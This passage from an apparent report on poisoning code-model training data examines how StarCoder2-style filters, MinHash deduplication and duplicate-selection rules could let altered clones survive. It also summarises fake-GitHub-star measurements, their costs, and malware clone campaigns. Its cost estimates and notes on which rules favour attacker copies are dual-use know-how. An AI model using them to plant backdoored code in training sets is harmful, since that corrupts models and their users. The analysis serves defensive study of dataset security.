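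Finally, stars could influence a quality classifier if builders used them to choose its training examples of good code. This route is the most indirect, but it could affect the most code, since the classifier might then misclassify other people's files as well. Wei and colleagues trained their classifier on 220,000 synthetic code files and 80,000 examples of programming instructions with answers, neither of which fake stars could have changed. However, builders have used popularity to choose training examples for classifiers of ordinary web text. Wei and colleagues report that the classifier for DCLM, a large web dataset, was trained partly on high-scoring posts from Reddit, where any account can vote. If a builder did the same with highly starred code, an attacker would probably need many fake examples, since a few among hundreds of thousands would have little effect.

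Someone with many accounts can imitate other social signals besides stars. The StarCoder team also trained on GitHub issues, the public discussions in which people report bugs and request features, and treated the number of participants as a sign of quality. It kept conversations between two or more users, but kept those with only one user only if they were fairly short. A second account would therefore have helped only longer conversations pass the filter. These discussions made up about 7% of the training data.

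### Closed models

Developers of closed models rarely publish such rules. In 2022, Xu and colleagues listed the training data of Codex, OpenAI's code model, and of Google's code model as unknown, though they knew that Codex drew on 54 million public repositories. With so many repositories, OpenAI is very unlikely to have set a star minimum like PolyCoder's, which fewer than 150,000 repositories across 12 languages met. It could still have applied one later, when it selected files. In 2023, *StarCoder* also described the training set of an early model behind GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, as unknown.

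*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* notes that recent reports on leading coding models rarely explain how developers built, filtered and weighted the data used to prepare a base model for agentic post-training. Its examples include Cursor's closed model, Composer 2, and GLM-5, whose developers mention roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests but do not detail their recipe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether five or even five thousand fake stars would affect what such a model learns.

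## StarCoder2: file rules and the removal of duplicates

BigCode published enough about its next models, StarCoder2, for outsiders to follow a file through almost every step of the pipeline. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, from February 2024, describes three models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and the dataset behind them. It mentions no minimum number of stars. Whether a planted file reached the training data therefore depended mainly on its licence, its form and its resemblance to other files, and stars mattered only in the choice between copies.

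### From the archive to a list of files

The StarCoder2 team took its source code from a snapshot of the Software Heritage archive dated 6 September 2023. For each GitHub repository, it used only the most recent archived version of the main branch. It then removed identical repositories by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a repository's entire contents. This step removes exact clones but keeps a clone whose README differs by one character, because its hash is different.

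According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the team had no licence record for 96.93% of repositories and had to detect licences from the files, as the builders of The Stack v3 later did. It likewise kept unlicensed code but excluded code under commercial licences and copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms. If this rule excludes a copyleft project but keeps an unlicensed copy of it, duplicate removal has no original to compare the copy with.

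### Rules for individual files

Most of the file rules target data and machine-generated text, which take up a lot of space and teach a model little about programming.

| Step | What it removes | Intended target | Effect on wrong or unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line limits | files with over 100,000 lines and, in most languages, files with an average line over 100 characters or any line over 1,000 | data and generated code | none if the code has lines of normal length |
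| Letter rule | files with less than 25% letters | data stored as code | none if the code is readable |
| Generated-file rule | files that a tool recognises as generated, or that carry a notice in the first five lines | output of other programs | none, and publishers write the notice themselves |
| Encoded-data rule | files with a very long encoded string, or mostly encoded text | data embedded in code | removes some malware by accident |
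| Rules by file type | long JSON and YAML files, web pages with little visible text, most plain text | repetitive data and markup | none on program code |
| Malware scan | files that match signatures of known malware | malware | removes known malware but not insecure code |

None of these steps runs a program or checks what it does. A sorting function that returns items in the wrong order can have the same line lengths and the same proportion of letters as a correct one.

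Ordinary code passes this part of the pipeline easily. The deduplicated dataset contained 56.93 million Python files, and the largest StarCoder2 model was trained on 56.19 million of them, or 98.7%. By volume the share was 82%, so the missing files were mostly large. Java and JavaScript are harder to compare because the team deliberately cut each to about 200 GB. A poisoned file made by changing one line of an ordinary program would probably pass about as often as other Python files, so its pass rate would be close to 1.

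Fifteen members of the BigCode community inspected data from about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130 of the extensions. They judged whole file types and could not have reviewed hundreds of millions of files one by one.

The team scanned for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and added signatures from another provider. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The number of malicious files may be far higher, because signatures describe only known malware and the team left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms. The outdated encryption mode from the first poisoning experiments would match no signature, since it is not malware. The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues, but not the documentation collected from websites.

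### How near-duplicate removal works

Software cannot compare every file with every other at this scale, since even the 784 million files left after deduplication form about 300 quadrillion pairs. Preferred Networks' *improve minhashlsh for deduplication on large scale dataset* describes the usual shortcut, which is to give each file a short signature and compare only files whose signatures partly match. This family of methods is called locality-sensitive hashing, and *LSHBloom* (2024) describes it as the established approach.

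The software first cuts each file into shingles, which are overlapping runs of tokens. With runs of five tokens, the six-token line "key = load ( path )" has two shingles, "key = load ( path" and "= load ( path )". The Jaccard similarity of two files, s, is the number of different shingles that they share, divided by the number that occur in either file:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose somebody inserts a ten-token line into a file of 1,000 tokens in which no shingle repeats. The original file has 996 shingles. The new line breaks up four of them and creates 14, so the two files share 992 out of 1,010 and s is 0.98.

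The next step, MinHash, estimates s without comparing the files directly. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the software records the smallest number in each file. Two files have the same smallest number if the shingle with the lowest number across the pair occurs in both. Each shingle is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the probability of a match is s. The software repeats this with, for example, 256 different hash functions, which gives each file a signature of 256 numbers. The share of matching numbers in two files' signatures should be roughly s.

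To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software divides each one into b bands of r numbers. If two files have exactly the same numbers in any band, it puts them in the same bucket. They agree on one whole band with probability s^r and differ somewhere in it with probability 1 − s^r. The probability that they differ in every band is (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of at least one match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

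With 32 bands of eight numbers, the probability rises steeply between moderate and high similarity.

| Similarity s | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 |
| 0.95 | practically 1 |

The file with the extra line, at 0.98, would therefore almost certainly match its original.

The threshold that builders report marks roughly where this curve is steep, so it isn't a sharp limit. StarCoder2 used a threshold of 0.7 with five-token shingles. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, reports that BigCode's implementation uses 256 hash functions. The division into 32 bands of eight is an illustration, and actual tools may divide the signature differently. The *MinHash + LSH* documentation for text-dedup, a tool by Chenghao Mou of the StarCoder2 team, lists the number of bands and the rows in each as settings that users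 can change.

BigCode's choices have varied too. The first version of The Stack used a threshold of 0.85 and single tokens as shingles, which record the tokens in a file but not their order. SantaCoder switched to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, which removed another 16% to 20% of files. Ben Allal and colleagues noted that a lower threshold removes more documents but makes processing take longer.

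The pipeline then treats files in the same bucket as duplicates and keeps one from each group. BigCode's released script also joins overlapping groups, so if file A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group even if A and C don't match.

### What thousands of copies add

Later chapters describe campaigns that published large numbers of cloned repositories. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 clones of a project with 200 source files and changes only the README. Each cloned source file has a similarity of 1 to its original, so the two always match. The pipeline reduces the 200,000 cloned files and the 200 originals to at most 200 files, which contain the same text it would have kept without the clones.

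If each clone instead contains the same poisoned version of one file, all 1,000 copies compete with the original for a single place.

Clones that differ moderately could still be removed as duplicates, because matches can form chains. At a similarity of 0.5, two files match only 12% of the time. But if 1,000 files all had that similarity to one another and the matches were independent, each would match about 118 others, and the script would almost certainly join them all into one group. Code written from scratch could escape removal, because the method compares text and cannot detect that two differently written files do the same thing or come from the same person.

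Chopra, of GitLab, measured how the threshold affects large sets of similar files. In ten large repositories with long histories, the median source file had 44 versions. Near-duplicate removal left two of them at a threshold of 0.7, but seven or eight at 0.9. The versions came from ordinary edits by honest programmers, so the numbers may not carry over to clones, but they show how much more repetition a builder lets in by requiring closer matches.

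The protection is also weaker in datasets that include repositories' histories. The Stack v2 contains one version of each repository, but some newer datasets contain files before and after each change. In a sample of 306 active repositories, Chopra found that a typical repository's full history was equivalent to 19 copies of its current code. Removing exact duplicates hardly helps, because each version differs slightly from the last, and Chopra knew of no history dataset that removes near-duplicates across versions. A poisoned line that stayed in a file through 30 later edits could appear in such a dataset about 30 times. Chopra trained no models, and the effect of near-identical versions on training is unknown.

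To make the pull requests in StarCoder2's data more varied, the team sampled them by repository. It kept a repository's only pull request with a probability of 0.8, and lowered the probability for repositories with more, down to 0.1 for those with 1,000. It kept just 100 from each larger repository. This rule prevents one big project from dominating, but it favours anyone who spreads material over sybil repositories. A single repository with 1,000 suitable pull requests would contribute about 100, while 1,000 repositories with one each would contribute about 800, provided that the texts differed enough to survive duplicate removal.

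### Which copy the pipeline keeps

When an altered file and its original land in the same group, the pipeline's selection rule determines which one it keeps. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the team preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, and otherwise the file with the latest commit. Its stated aim was to preserve repository context. StarCoder2 trained on all of a repository's files together, and a random choice among clones could scatter one project's files across many repositories. The team used popularity to prevent this and did not claim that popular code was safer.

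BigCode's code contains more than one rule for choosing which duplicate to keep. Chopra reports that the program that produced The Stack v2 has an optional setting that ranks copies by licence, then stars, forks and the date of the latest revision. A simpler script that BigCode released for smaller jobs keeps whichever file comes first in the input. Hugging Face's *minhash dedup*, a similar script, also keeps the first file in each group. datatrove, a widely used data-processing library from Hugging Face, keeps an arbitrary file.

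These differences could decide the result for an attacker who publishes 1,000 altered clones of one file.

| Rule | Where it occurs | Likely survivor among one original and 1,000 altered clones |
|---|---|---|
| Most stars first | The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code | the original, unless a clone has more stars |
| Stars and forks, then latest commit | StarCoder2, according to its paper | the original if it is popular, a clone if none of the copies has stars or forks |
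| Licence, then stars, forks and date | BigCode's large-scale program with ranking on | the original if the licences rank equally and it is popular |
| First in the input | BigCode's simpler script | depends on the order, and in random order a clone 99.9% of the time |
| Arbitrary | datatrove | probably a clone |
| Newest first | Chopra's recommendation | a clone |

Cloning can help an attacker even though deduplication keeps only one copy. If that copy is chosen effectively at random, each additional clone raises the odds that it is an altered one. Ranking copies by stars removes this advantage for files from popular projects, but not for files from repositories with no stars, where a single fake star would decide which copy is kept. StarCoder2 breaks ties in favor of the later commit, which a copy usually has, so the attacker might not need any fake stars.

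The test results support Chopra's recommendation to keep the newest version. BigCode's simpler script, run on histories sorted by hash, kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample. Keeping the newest raised this to 94% and took almost no extra space. The age of a file also matters for security. According to an earlier study that Chopra cites, 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had a newer version in their repository, and about one in six of those newer versions fixed a bug. A model can therefore learn known mistakes from its training data without any attacker.

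Keeping the newest version therefore makes sense within one repository's history. Chopra also suggests it for choosing between copies from different repositories, but did not test that case, in which whoever published last would benefit. Commit dates are also weak evidence because programmers can set them.

Stars had a more limited role in the first version of The Stack. For each file, BigCode recorded the repository with the most stars that contained it. A clone with enough fake stars could have replaced the original project in this record, but the text of the file would have been the same.

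### Selecting repositories by their internal links

StarCoder2's rules mostly apply to one file at a time. Nvidia's 2026 recipe for midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its final preparation for particular tasks, adds a test of whole repositories. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that the team searched for references between files, such as imports in Python and includes in C, across 14 programming languages. The team kept a repository if at least 20% of its code files imported another file in the same repository. The minimum for Ruby was 10%, because a common Ruby framework loads files automatically, so the search misses many references. The team left out languages such as Shell, R and Swift, where the search would recover few links.

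Coding agents have to use code defined far from where they are working, and Nvidia's team wanted examples that teach this. Many repositories are collections of exercises or scripts that never refer to one another. After selection and filtering, 7.4 million records with about 104 billion tokens remained. The team put related files next to each other so the model could learn to predict code from other files it had already read.

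Passing the test is evidence that a repository is organised as a connected project. It doesn't show that the project runs, that the imported code does anything useful, or that its author is honest. A repository with ten code files can pass if two of them import another file, even if the other eight are unrelated. The test also can't distinguish a clone from its original, because both have the same imports. Faking a connected project from scratch takes more work than buying a few stars, though language models have made it much easier, as a later chapter describes.

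Another of Nvidia's filters, which dropped repositories that lost most of their files in deduplication, may do more against clones. If deduplication compared files across repositories, a clone would usually lose nearly all its files, and the filter would then discard the rest, including any malicious file the attacker had added. StarCoder2's method would remove the copied files but could keep the added one. However, the only deduplication that Nvidia's paper describes at this stage compares file paths within a single repository, which would not reveal a clone.

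## StarScout: measuring fake stars across GitHub

The first code-poisoning papers assumed that an attacker could fake a repository's stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people do. Its detector, StarScout, searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 and found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, North Carolina State University and the security company Socket, were mainly concerned with malware, but their figures also matter for training data because they show what fake stars cost and how long the repositories that have them last.

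He, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a lower total in the first version of *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* than in the published version, so articles about the study may quote either number. In the published version, they say they know of only one earlier academic study of the market, by Du and colleagues (2020). Du and colleagues used decoys to identify 1,023 accounts that supplied stars, then trained classifiers that flagged another 63,872. They did not measure which repositories received the stars.

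### How people get fake stars

Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, on their own websites, in messaging apps and on shopping platforms. On exchanges, users earn a reward for starring one another's repositories. A project can also promise gifts to anyone who stars it, as the makers of the database OceanBase once did. Hao He and colleagues count all of these stars as fake because they don't express real interest in the code, and GitHub's rules forbid all of them.

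The paper gives a price range of $0.10 to $2.00 a star, but the most expensive of the seven sellers listed in its appendix charged $1.62. The researchers found these sellers through Google in July 2024.

| Price per star | Smallest order | Cost of that order | Promised delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 stars | $10 | within a week |
| $0.12 | 50 stars | $6 | hours |
| $0.12 | 20 stars | $2.40 | immediate |
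| $0.21 to $0.41 | 100 stars | $21 to $41 | hours |
| $0.38 | 100 stars | $38 | not given |
| $0.67 | 100 stars | $67 | hours |
| $1.62 | 50 stars | $81 | 7 to 30 days |

A blog post on ai.rud.is (2026) gives a range of $0.03 to $0.85 per star. That would make stars cheaper still, but the post relies on someone else's investigation.

### How the detector works

StarScout uses GH Archive, the activity log that Hugging Face also used. The log records which account starred which repository and when, and it contains 326 million stars for the study period. He and colleagues reasoned that sellers of fake stars cannot easily hide two habits. Sellers either register new accounts and abandon them after use, or they reuse accounts for many customers, and those accounts must act within a short period to meet promised delivery times.

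The researchers call the first habit the low-activity signature. An account fits it if the account starred exactly one repository and did at most one other thing, such as forking that repository on the same day. Many honest people open an account, star one project and never return, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them starred the same repository. The researchers chose 50 because it is often the smallest order sellers accept.

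The second habit produces the lockstep signature, in which a group of accounts repeatedly stars the same repositories at about the same time. The definition has four settings: a number of accounts n, a number of repositories m, a share ρ and a length of time Δt. A set of accounts U and a set of repositories R are in lockstep if

- U contains at least n accounts and R at least m repositories, and
- for every repository in R, at least ρ × n of the accounts in U starred it within some period of length Δt.

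He and colleagues set n to 50, m to 10, ρ to 0.5 and Δt to 30 days. StarScout therefore looks for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

In a smaller, hypothetical case with n = 4, m = 3 and the other settings unchanged, each repository needs stars from two of the accounts within 30 days.

| | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
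|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 January | 14 February | |
| Account B | 5 January | | 4 April |
| Account C | 9 January | 20 February | 11 April |
| Account D | | 2 June | 30 April |

X has three stars within six days, Y has two within six days, and Z has three within 26 days. D's star on Y in June comes too late to count, but two stars are enough. The group is in lockstep, although only C starred all three repositories. If C had starred Y on 20 March instead, no two of Y's stars would be within 30 days of each other. Only X and Z would then qualify, which is too few repositories for the group to be in lockstep.

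StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake Likes, because checking every possible group of accounts and repositories would take far too long. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the period and the group to find the largest set of accounts that acted together. This is fast, but it can miss groups. StarScout also divides the data into overlapping six-month periods because the whole record is too large to search at once.

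Accounts that sell stars also star famous projects, apparently to look normal, and those projects have done nothing wrong. StarScout's last step therefore keeps a repository in its results only if it meets two conditions. In at least one month, it must have received more than 50 fake stars, and these must have made up more than half of its new stars. Fake stars must also make up more than 10% of its total. A repository with 300 stars meets both conditions if 120 of them arrived in one month and 80 of those were suspicious. The same 80 stars would not be enough for a project that gained 5,000 that month.

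The figure of 6.0 million stars predates this last step and covers 26,254 repositories, with 4.93 million stars from the lockstep signature and 1.06 million from the low-activity one. The last step left 18,617 repositories that had probably run a fake star campaign, with 3.81 million fake stars from 301,000 accounts, an average of about 205 per repository and 13 per account.

### How far to trust the count

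He and colleagues tested StarScout on a list of accounts and repositories from the Stargazers Ghost Network, a malware operation that the next chapter describes. They did not buy stars for the test because that would have funded the sellers. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). These rates may not apply to other campaigns. The lockstep signature should detect a network that uses thousands of accounts together, but it may miss someone who stars a project in return for a gift, since that person may have an ordinary account with a long history.

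It is harder to tell how many flagged repositories are innocent, because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a star is fake. Instead, the researchers checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared by January 2025. For comparison, they took 10,000 random repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred such repositories.

| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
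|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | 5.03% | 3.54% |
| Low-activity signature, before the last step | 14.38% | 19.19% |
| Low-activity signature, after it | 79.36% | 72.29% |
| Lockstep signature, before the last step | 82.03% | 23.03% |
| Lockstep signature, after it | 90.70% | 48.83% |
| Both signatures, after the last step | 90.42% | 57.07% |

Repositories with campaigns disappeared about 18 times as often as the random ones. This is strong evidence that most of them broke GitHub's rules, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake, because GitHub removes malware whether or not its stars are real. The low-activity signature is unreliable without the last step, because about 86% of the repositories it flagged were still online.

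He and colleagues say their evidence does not justify punishing anyone. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, about 180 of them would be innocent, so the paper names individual repositories only when they are obviously malicious.

The count also leaves out small campaigns. A repository with 20 fake stars never appears in it, because every part of the detector has a minimum of 25 or 50. This gap is important for training data because several dataset builders require only five or ten stars, and the study cannot show how many people fake just enough to meet that requirement.

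### How common the campaigns are

Fake stars became more common in 2022 and surged in 2024, but remained a small fraction of all stars. He et al. report that they never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month. The maximum was probably somewhat higher, since by their own totals the 3.81 million stars from campaigns are 1.2% of all stars over the whole period.

The share of repositories is much larger. In July 2024, the peak month, 3,499 repositories with campaigns made up 16.66% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. ai.rud.is describes this as nearly 17% of all repositories with 50 or more stars, which is a much larger group. That group includes any library that collected 2,000 stars over ten years, even if it never gained 50 in one month. Far fewer than one in six repositories in a dataset with a 50-star minimum would therefore have campaigns, especially as most repositories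 with campaigns soon disappear.

Only 78 of these 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's Trending page, which lists projects attracting unusual attention, with at most 25 in any month. The true count is probably higher, because the archive the researchers used covers only five programming languages. They conclude that the page's algorithm filters out most false popularity. Another 229 repositories were linked to a total of 738 installable software packages. About 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them.

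Campaign repositories also tend to be active only briefly. For 83.90% of them, fewer than ten days passed between the first and last event in the log. Accounts with the lockstep signature, however, stay active for about as long as ordinary accounts that star repositories.

About 78% of the accounts do almost nothing except star repositories. Another 7% also fork them, and the researchers suspect that the owners of these accounts sell forks too. That would matter for StarCoder2, which prefers copies with more stars and forks. The remaining 15% look more realistic because they also create repositories and upload code. After examining a sample, the researchers thought that some of these accounts publish artificial repositories to avoid detection. If so, the star market adds filler code to GitHub, though nobody has measured how much of it reaches a training dataset.

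### What the repositories contained

Because GH Archive records events and not files, He and colleagues had little more than the names of the 90.42% of campaign repositories that had disappeared. The most common words in these names included "bot" (1,071 times), "free" (856), "crack" (721) and "hack" (357). Most names suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware, so the researchers infer that most of the deleted ones did too.

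Of the 1,783 repositories still available, the researchers examined every one that had been on the Trending page or was linked to a package, and a random sample of 299 from the rest. In the random sample, 31.1% were spam or attempts to trick people into downloading malware. Tutorials and demonstrations made up 20.4%, AI projects 15.1%, tools and applications 13.0% and blockchain projects 10.0%. AI projects made up a larger share, 32.1%, of the repositories that had reached the Trending page. One person sorted the repositories, with a language model as a second opinion, and the researchers warn that some well-disguised malware may have been placed in the harmless categories.

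A crawler that arrived months after a campaign would thus find mostly ordinary-looking software whose owners wanted attention. Startups sometimes buy stars to impress investors, and some developers buy them to improve their job prospects. The study found this kind of self-promotion, along with malware and spam. It did not examine whether anyone had published code to influence a language model, and the deleted files are no longer on GitHub for others to check.

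World of Code, an archive that researchers use to study public software, contains only a small portion of the deleted repositories, so a large archive can evidently miss short-lived repositories. World of Code finds repositories differently from a dataset builder, however, so Software Heritage or a commercial crawl may have saved a different share.

### Whether fake stars attract real ones

A fake-star campaign would be cheaper if the first bought stars attracted real users who added their own. He et al. tested this by tracking repositories monthly and estimating how many real stars followed earlier real or fake ones. Their preferred model, fitted to 12,738 monthly observations, compares each repository with itself over time to remove the influence of lasting differences between projects.

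| Earlier change | Real stars one month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | 0.36% more | 0.15% more | 0.10% more |
| 1% more fake stars | 0.07% more | 0.03% more | 0.04% fewer |

On these estimates, doubling the fake stars in one month goes with roughly 5% more real stars in the next, while doubling the real stars goes with about 29% more. After two months, fake stars go with fewer real stars. The researchers don't claim to have proved causation. For example, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people soon lose interest in.

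Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested cause and effect directly. They took 622 new Python packages with public GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars in May 2023. People they knew starred all 100, and they also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. The bought stars arrived over a few days from accounts that were all created about three weeks earlier. By the end, the typical repository among those 25 had 69 more stars than the untreated ones, and the typical repository among the other 75 had 19 more.

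The researchers compared downloads at five points over about five months and detected no effect from the extra stars. They also didn't find more forks, pull requests or genuine stars. Only 25 repositories received bought stars, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and Shen and Sood say a larger or longer campaign might still work. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the brief lift that He and colleagues found, because that lift was small and came from much larger campaigns.

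Fake stars can fail as advertising and still get a repository into a training dataset. Programmers can look at the documentation, notice that nobody discusses the project and ignore its stars, but a rule that keeps repositories with at least 50 stars counts every star equally. If the fake stars attract few real ones, though, the attacker has to pay for nearly every star that the rule requires.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

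No later study seems to have repeated the search across all of GitHub. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) checked the stars of a small group of frameworks for building multi-agent AI systems. It flagged a star if it had at least two of three warning signs: a new account, an empty profile, and an hour in which the repository gained 50 or more stars. For one framework, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. But AutoGPT, an early AI agent, also had bursts of stars that matched the popularity of its demonstration. The method finds unusual stars but cannot prove that they are fake. This problem may be worst in AI, where real enthusiasm also arrives suddenly.

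Criminals still use fake stars. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) lists them as one of four ways to make a repository more visible in GitHub's search. Another is to update a trivial file automatically and very often so that the project looks active. This might also influence a dataset, since StarCoder2's pipeline used the latest commit as a tie-breaker between copies.

The security company Check Point found a campaign in 2026 that used fake popularity to spread cryptocurrency-stealing programs, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026). At least six GitHub accounts promoted the programs through repositories with more than 5,000 recorded downloads. The attackers apparently faked downloads on another site, SourceForge, where about 37,460 of 44,000 downloads seemed to come from Android devices that could not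 run the software.

The Russian news report *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of malicious repositories for gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face that used hundreds of thousands of stars as part of the deception. If that is right, the wave involved at least a twentieth as many stars as all the campaigns StarScout found in five and a half years.

Outsiders now have less information for checking such claims. In June, GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see who had starred it, because spammers were collecting the names. The change broke the public charts of projects' star growth on Tianzhou's website, as *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports. In September, GitHub added a replacement that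 provides a history of star counts without names, described in *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (GitHub, 2026).

A dataset builder can use these counts to spot a sudden jump, but not to see whether the same accounts starred ten other repositories that month. Both of StarScout's signatures depend on knowing which accounts gave the stars. But StarScout took its data from the event log, and a similar log, gitwal's *GitHub activity archive*, still listed star events with account names on 10 September 2026. That archive covers only 43% of the hours since 2013, so repeating the study may be possible but would need a more complete source.

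### What it costs to pass a star minimum

The price range lets us estimate the cost of reaching three star counts from earlier chapters: PolyCoder's minimum of 50, Yan and colleagues' minimum of 100, and the 600 that Schuster and colleagues mentioned.

| Stars needed | At $0.10 each | At $2.00 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5 | $100 |
| 100 | $10 | $200 |
| 600 | $60 | $1,200 |

The cheapest listed seller has a minimum order of 100 stars, so the lowest available price for 50 is $6, from another seller. The smallest listed order costs $2.40 and provides more than enough stars to pass a filter that requires five or ten.

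These costs would be small for an attacker with one repository. Ten sybil repositories with 600 stars each would cost $600 to $12,000, and 1,000 repositories with 100 stars each would cost $10,000 to $200,000. The larger plan would require 100,000 stars, less than 3% of the number in the campaigns that He and colleagues found, so the market could probably supply them. Someone who already controls many accounts would not have to buy any.

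If planted repositories disappeared as often as the campaign repositories in the study, about one in ten would remain for a later crawl. This would raise the cost of each surviving repository with 100 stars from $10–$200 to about $100–$2,100. Timing could matter even more, because a builder like Hugging Face takes a single snapshot, and a repository that is online for only ten days has a 2.7% chance of being there on a randomly chosen day of the year.

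Both calculations may overstate the attacker's difficulties. The log records when a repository was last active, not when it went offline, so a repository with ten days of activity may have been available for months. GitHub probably removed most of the others because they contained malware, and its moderators would have much less reason to remove a project with working code and one outdated encryption setting.

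GitHub also removes fake stars without removing the repository. One supposed game cheat stayed online after losing almost all of its 149 fake stars, and a dataset builder who checked it then would have rejected it under a 50-star minimum. But another repository still had 175 of its 197 fake stars a year later. It looked like a Python machine-learning project at first, and its owner added a link to malware six months after creating it. A crawler that visited during those six months would have found a project that looked popular and harmless.

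## The cloned-repository campaigns of 2023 and 2024

Criminals have published far more sybil repositories on GitHub than any poisoning experiment has used. Two operations became well known in 2024. In one, attackers copied real projects and added malware, a tactic called repository confusion because it relies on people mistaking the copy for the original. In the other, a group called the Stargazers Ghost Network used thousands of accounts to spread malware and sold fake stars. Both groups wanted to infect computers, and security companies found no sign that they were interested in language models. But their repositories were public, so anyone collecting code from GitHub at the time could have downloaded them.

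### The campaign that Apiiro reported

The security company Apiiro described the copying campaign in *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024) and traced it to May 2023. At first, the malware was on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and the GitHub repositories contained only an instruction to install it. According to Veracode's *Respawning Malware Persists on PyPI*, PyPI's security team removed one of these packages on 15 May 2023, and a replacement with a new name appeared two and a half minutes later. The attacker then changed all 20 of their repositories to install the new package.

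That summer the attackers began fetching the malware directly. Trend Micro's *Infection Techniques Across Supply Chains and Codebases* examines a copy of a real tool for the chat service Discord. The attackers had added a malicious command to the copy's Python files, after 521 spaces that pushed it past the edge of the screen. Anyone who ran the tool also ran the command, which eventually installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

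From November 2023, Apiiro found similar code in far more repositories. The attackers copied existing projects, added a loader (a short piece of code that fetches and runs the main malware), and uploaded the copies under the same names. They then used software to fork each copy thousands of times, and promoted the copies in forums and chat groups. Most of the projects were obscure, such as bots for gaining followers on social networks. Apiiro thought this helped the attackers, because people were more likely to mistake a copy for the original if they barely knew the project.

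### How many copies there were

Apiiro detected similar malicious code in more than 100,000 repositories. Its estimate of "millions" also includes copies that GitHub had already removed. Apiiro could not document most of those, because they usually disappeared within hours, and its introduction says only "presumably millions". Dark Reading's headline, *Millions of Malicious Repositories Flood GitHub*, drops the "presumably", although the article gives 100,000, or more than a million "by some estimates". Checkmarx's *GitHub Repos Used for Distributing Malware* repeats the 100,000 without a count of its own. Both numbers therefore come from Apiiro alone, which sells a detector for malicious code.

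Apiiro added that the 1% of copies that escape removal "still amount to thousands". It did not explain how it arrived at 1%, and the figure is probably a rough impression. "Thousands" would best fit a total of several hundred thousand copies, since 1% of 100,000 is only 1,000 and 1% of two million is 20,000.

According to Apiiro, GitHub's automatic removal mainly caught the mass forks. It missed many other copies, including those that the attackers had uploaded by hand. GitHub deleted most of the malicious repositories after Apiiro reported them, but the campaign continued.

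GitHub told Dark Reading that it hosted more than 420 million repositories, so 100,000 copies would be about one in 4,200. The copies contained much less variety than 100,000 separate projects would. Apiiro mentions hundreds of copied projects, which works out to hundreds of copies of each.

### The Stargazers Ghost Network

*Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) describes an operation that needed very little code. Terefos's employer, the security company Check Point, found more than 2,200 malicious repositories within a short period. A typical one had a README, which GitHub displays on the repository's front page, that advertised a game cheat or pirated program and linked to a download. The malware was on another website or in a password-protected archive that scanners could not read, attached to a different repository.

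The group divided the work among several accounts.

| Role | What the account did | What usually happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository account | owned the page with the download link | stayed online |
| Commit account | edited the link | often stayed online, though GitHub banned some |
| Release account | hosted the malware | GitHub banned it first |
| Stargazer accounts | starred and forked the page | stayed online |

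When GitHub banned a release account, the group uploaded the malware elsewhere and changed the link on the starred page, which otherwise stayed as it was. One repository went through six links between 28 May and 10 June 2024. Terefos thought that software detected the bans and made the repairs. GitHub removed about 1,559 of the network's repositories from May 2024 onwards, but Check Point found 211 active ones that the group had updated in June.

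Terefos estimated that the network had more than 3,000 accounts, some of them stolen from real users. One stolen account owned a project from 2021 that 25 other accounts had forked. A malicious link appeared in the project's README in June 2024. Stolen accounts are harder to recognise as sybils because they have a genuine history.

The group advertised its services on a criminal forum, where 100 stars cost $10, the same as the lowest price that He and colleagues found. Terefos used the advertised prices to estimate that the activity he saw between mid-May and mid-June 2024 earned the group about $8,000, which he considered a small part of its real income that month. He estimated its total income since 2022 at about $100,000. Both figures are rough, because he saw only some of the activity and could not check what customers paid.

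The same seller was still advertising in February 2025, after the report came out, according to Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83*. Sophos also found 133 repositories with hidden malware, most of which had three contributors with separate roles. The repositories may have belonged to a customer of the network, a competitor or someone working alone.

### What a crawl would have collected

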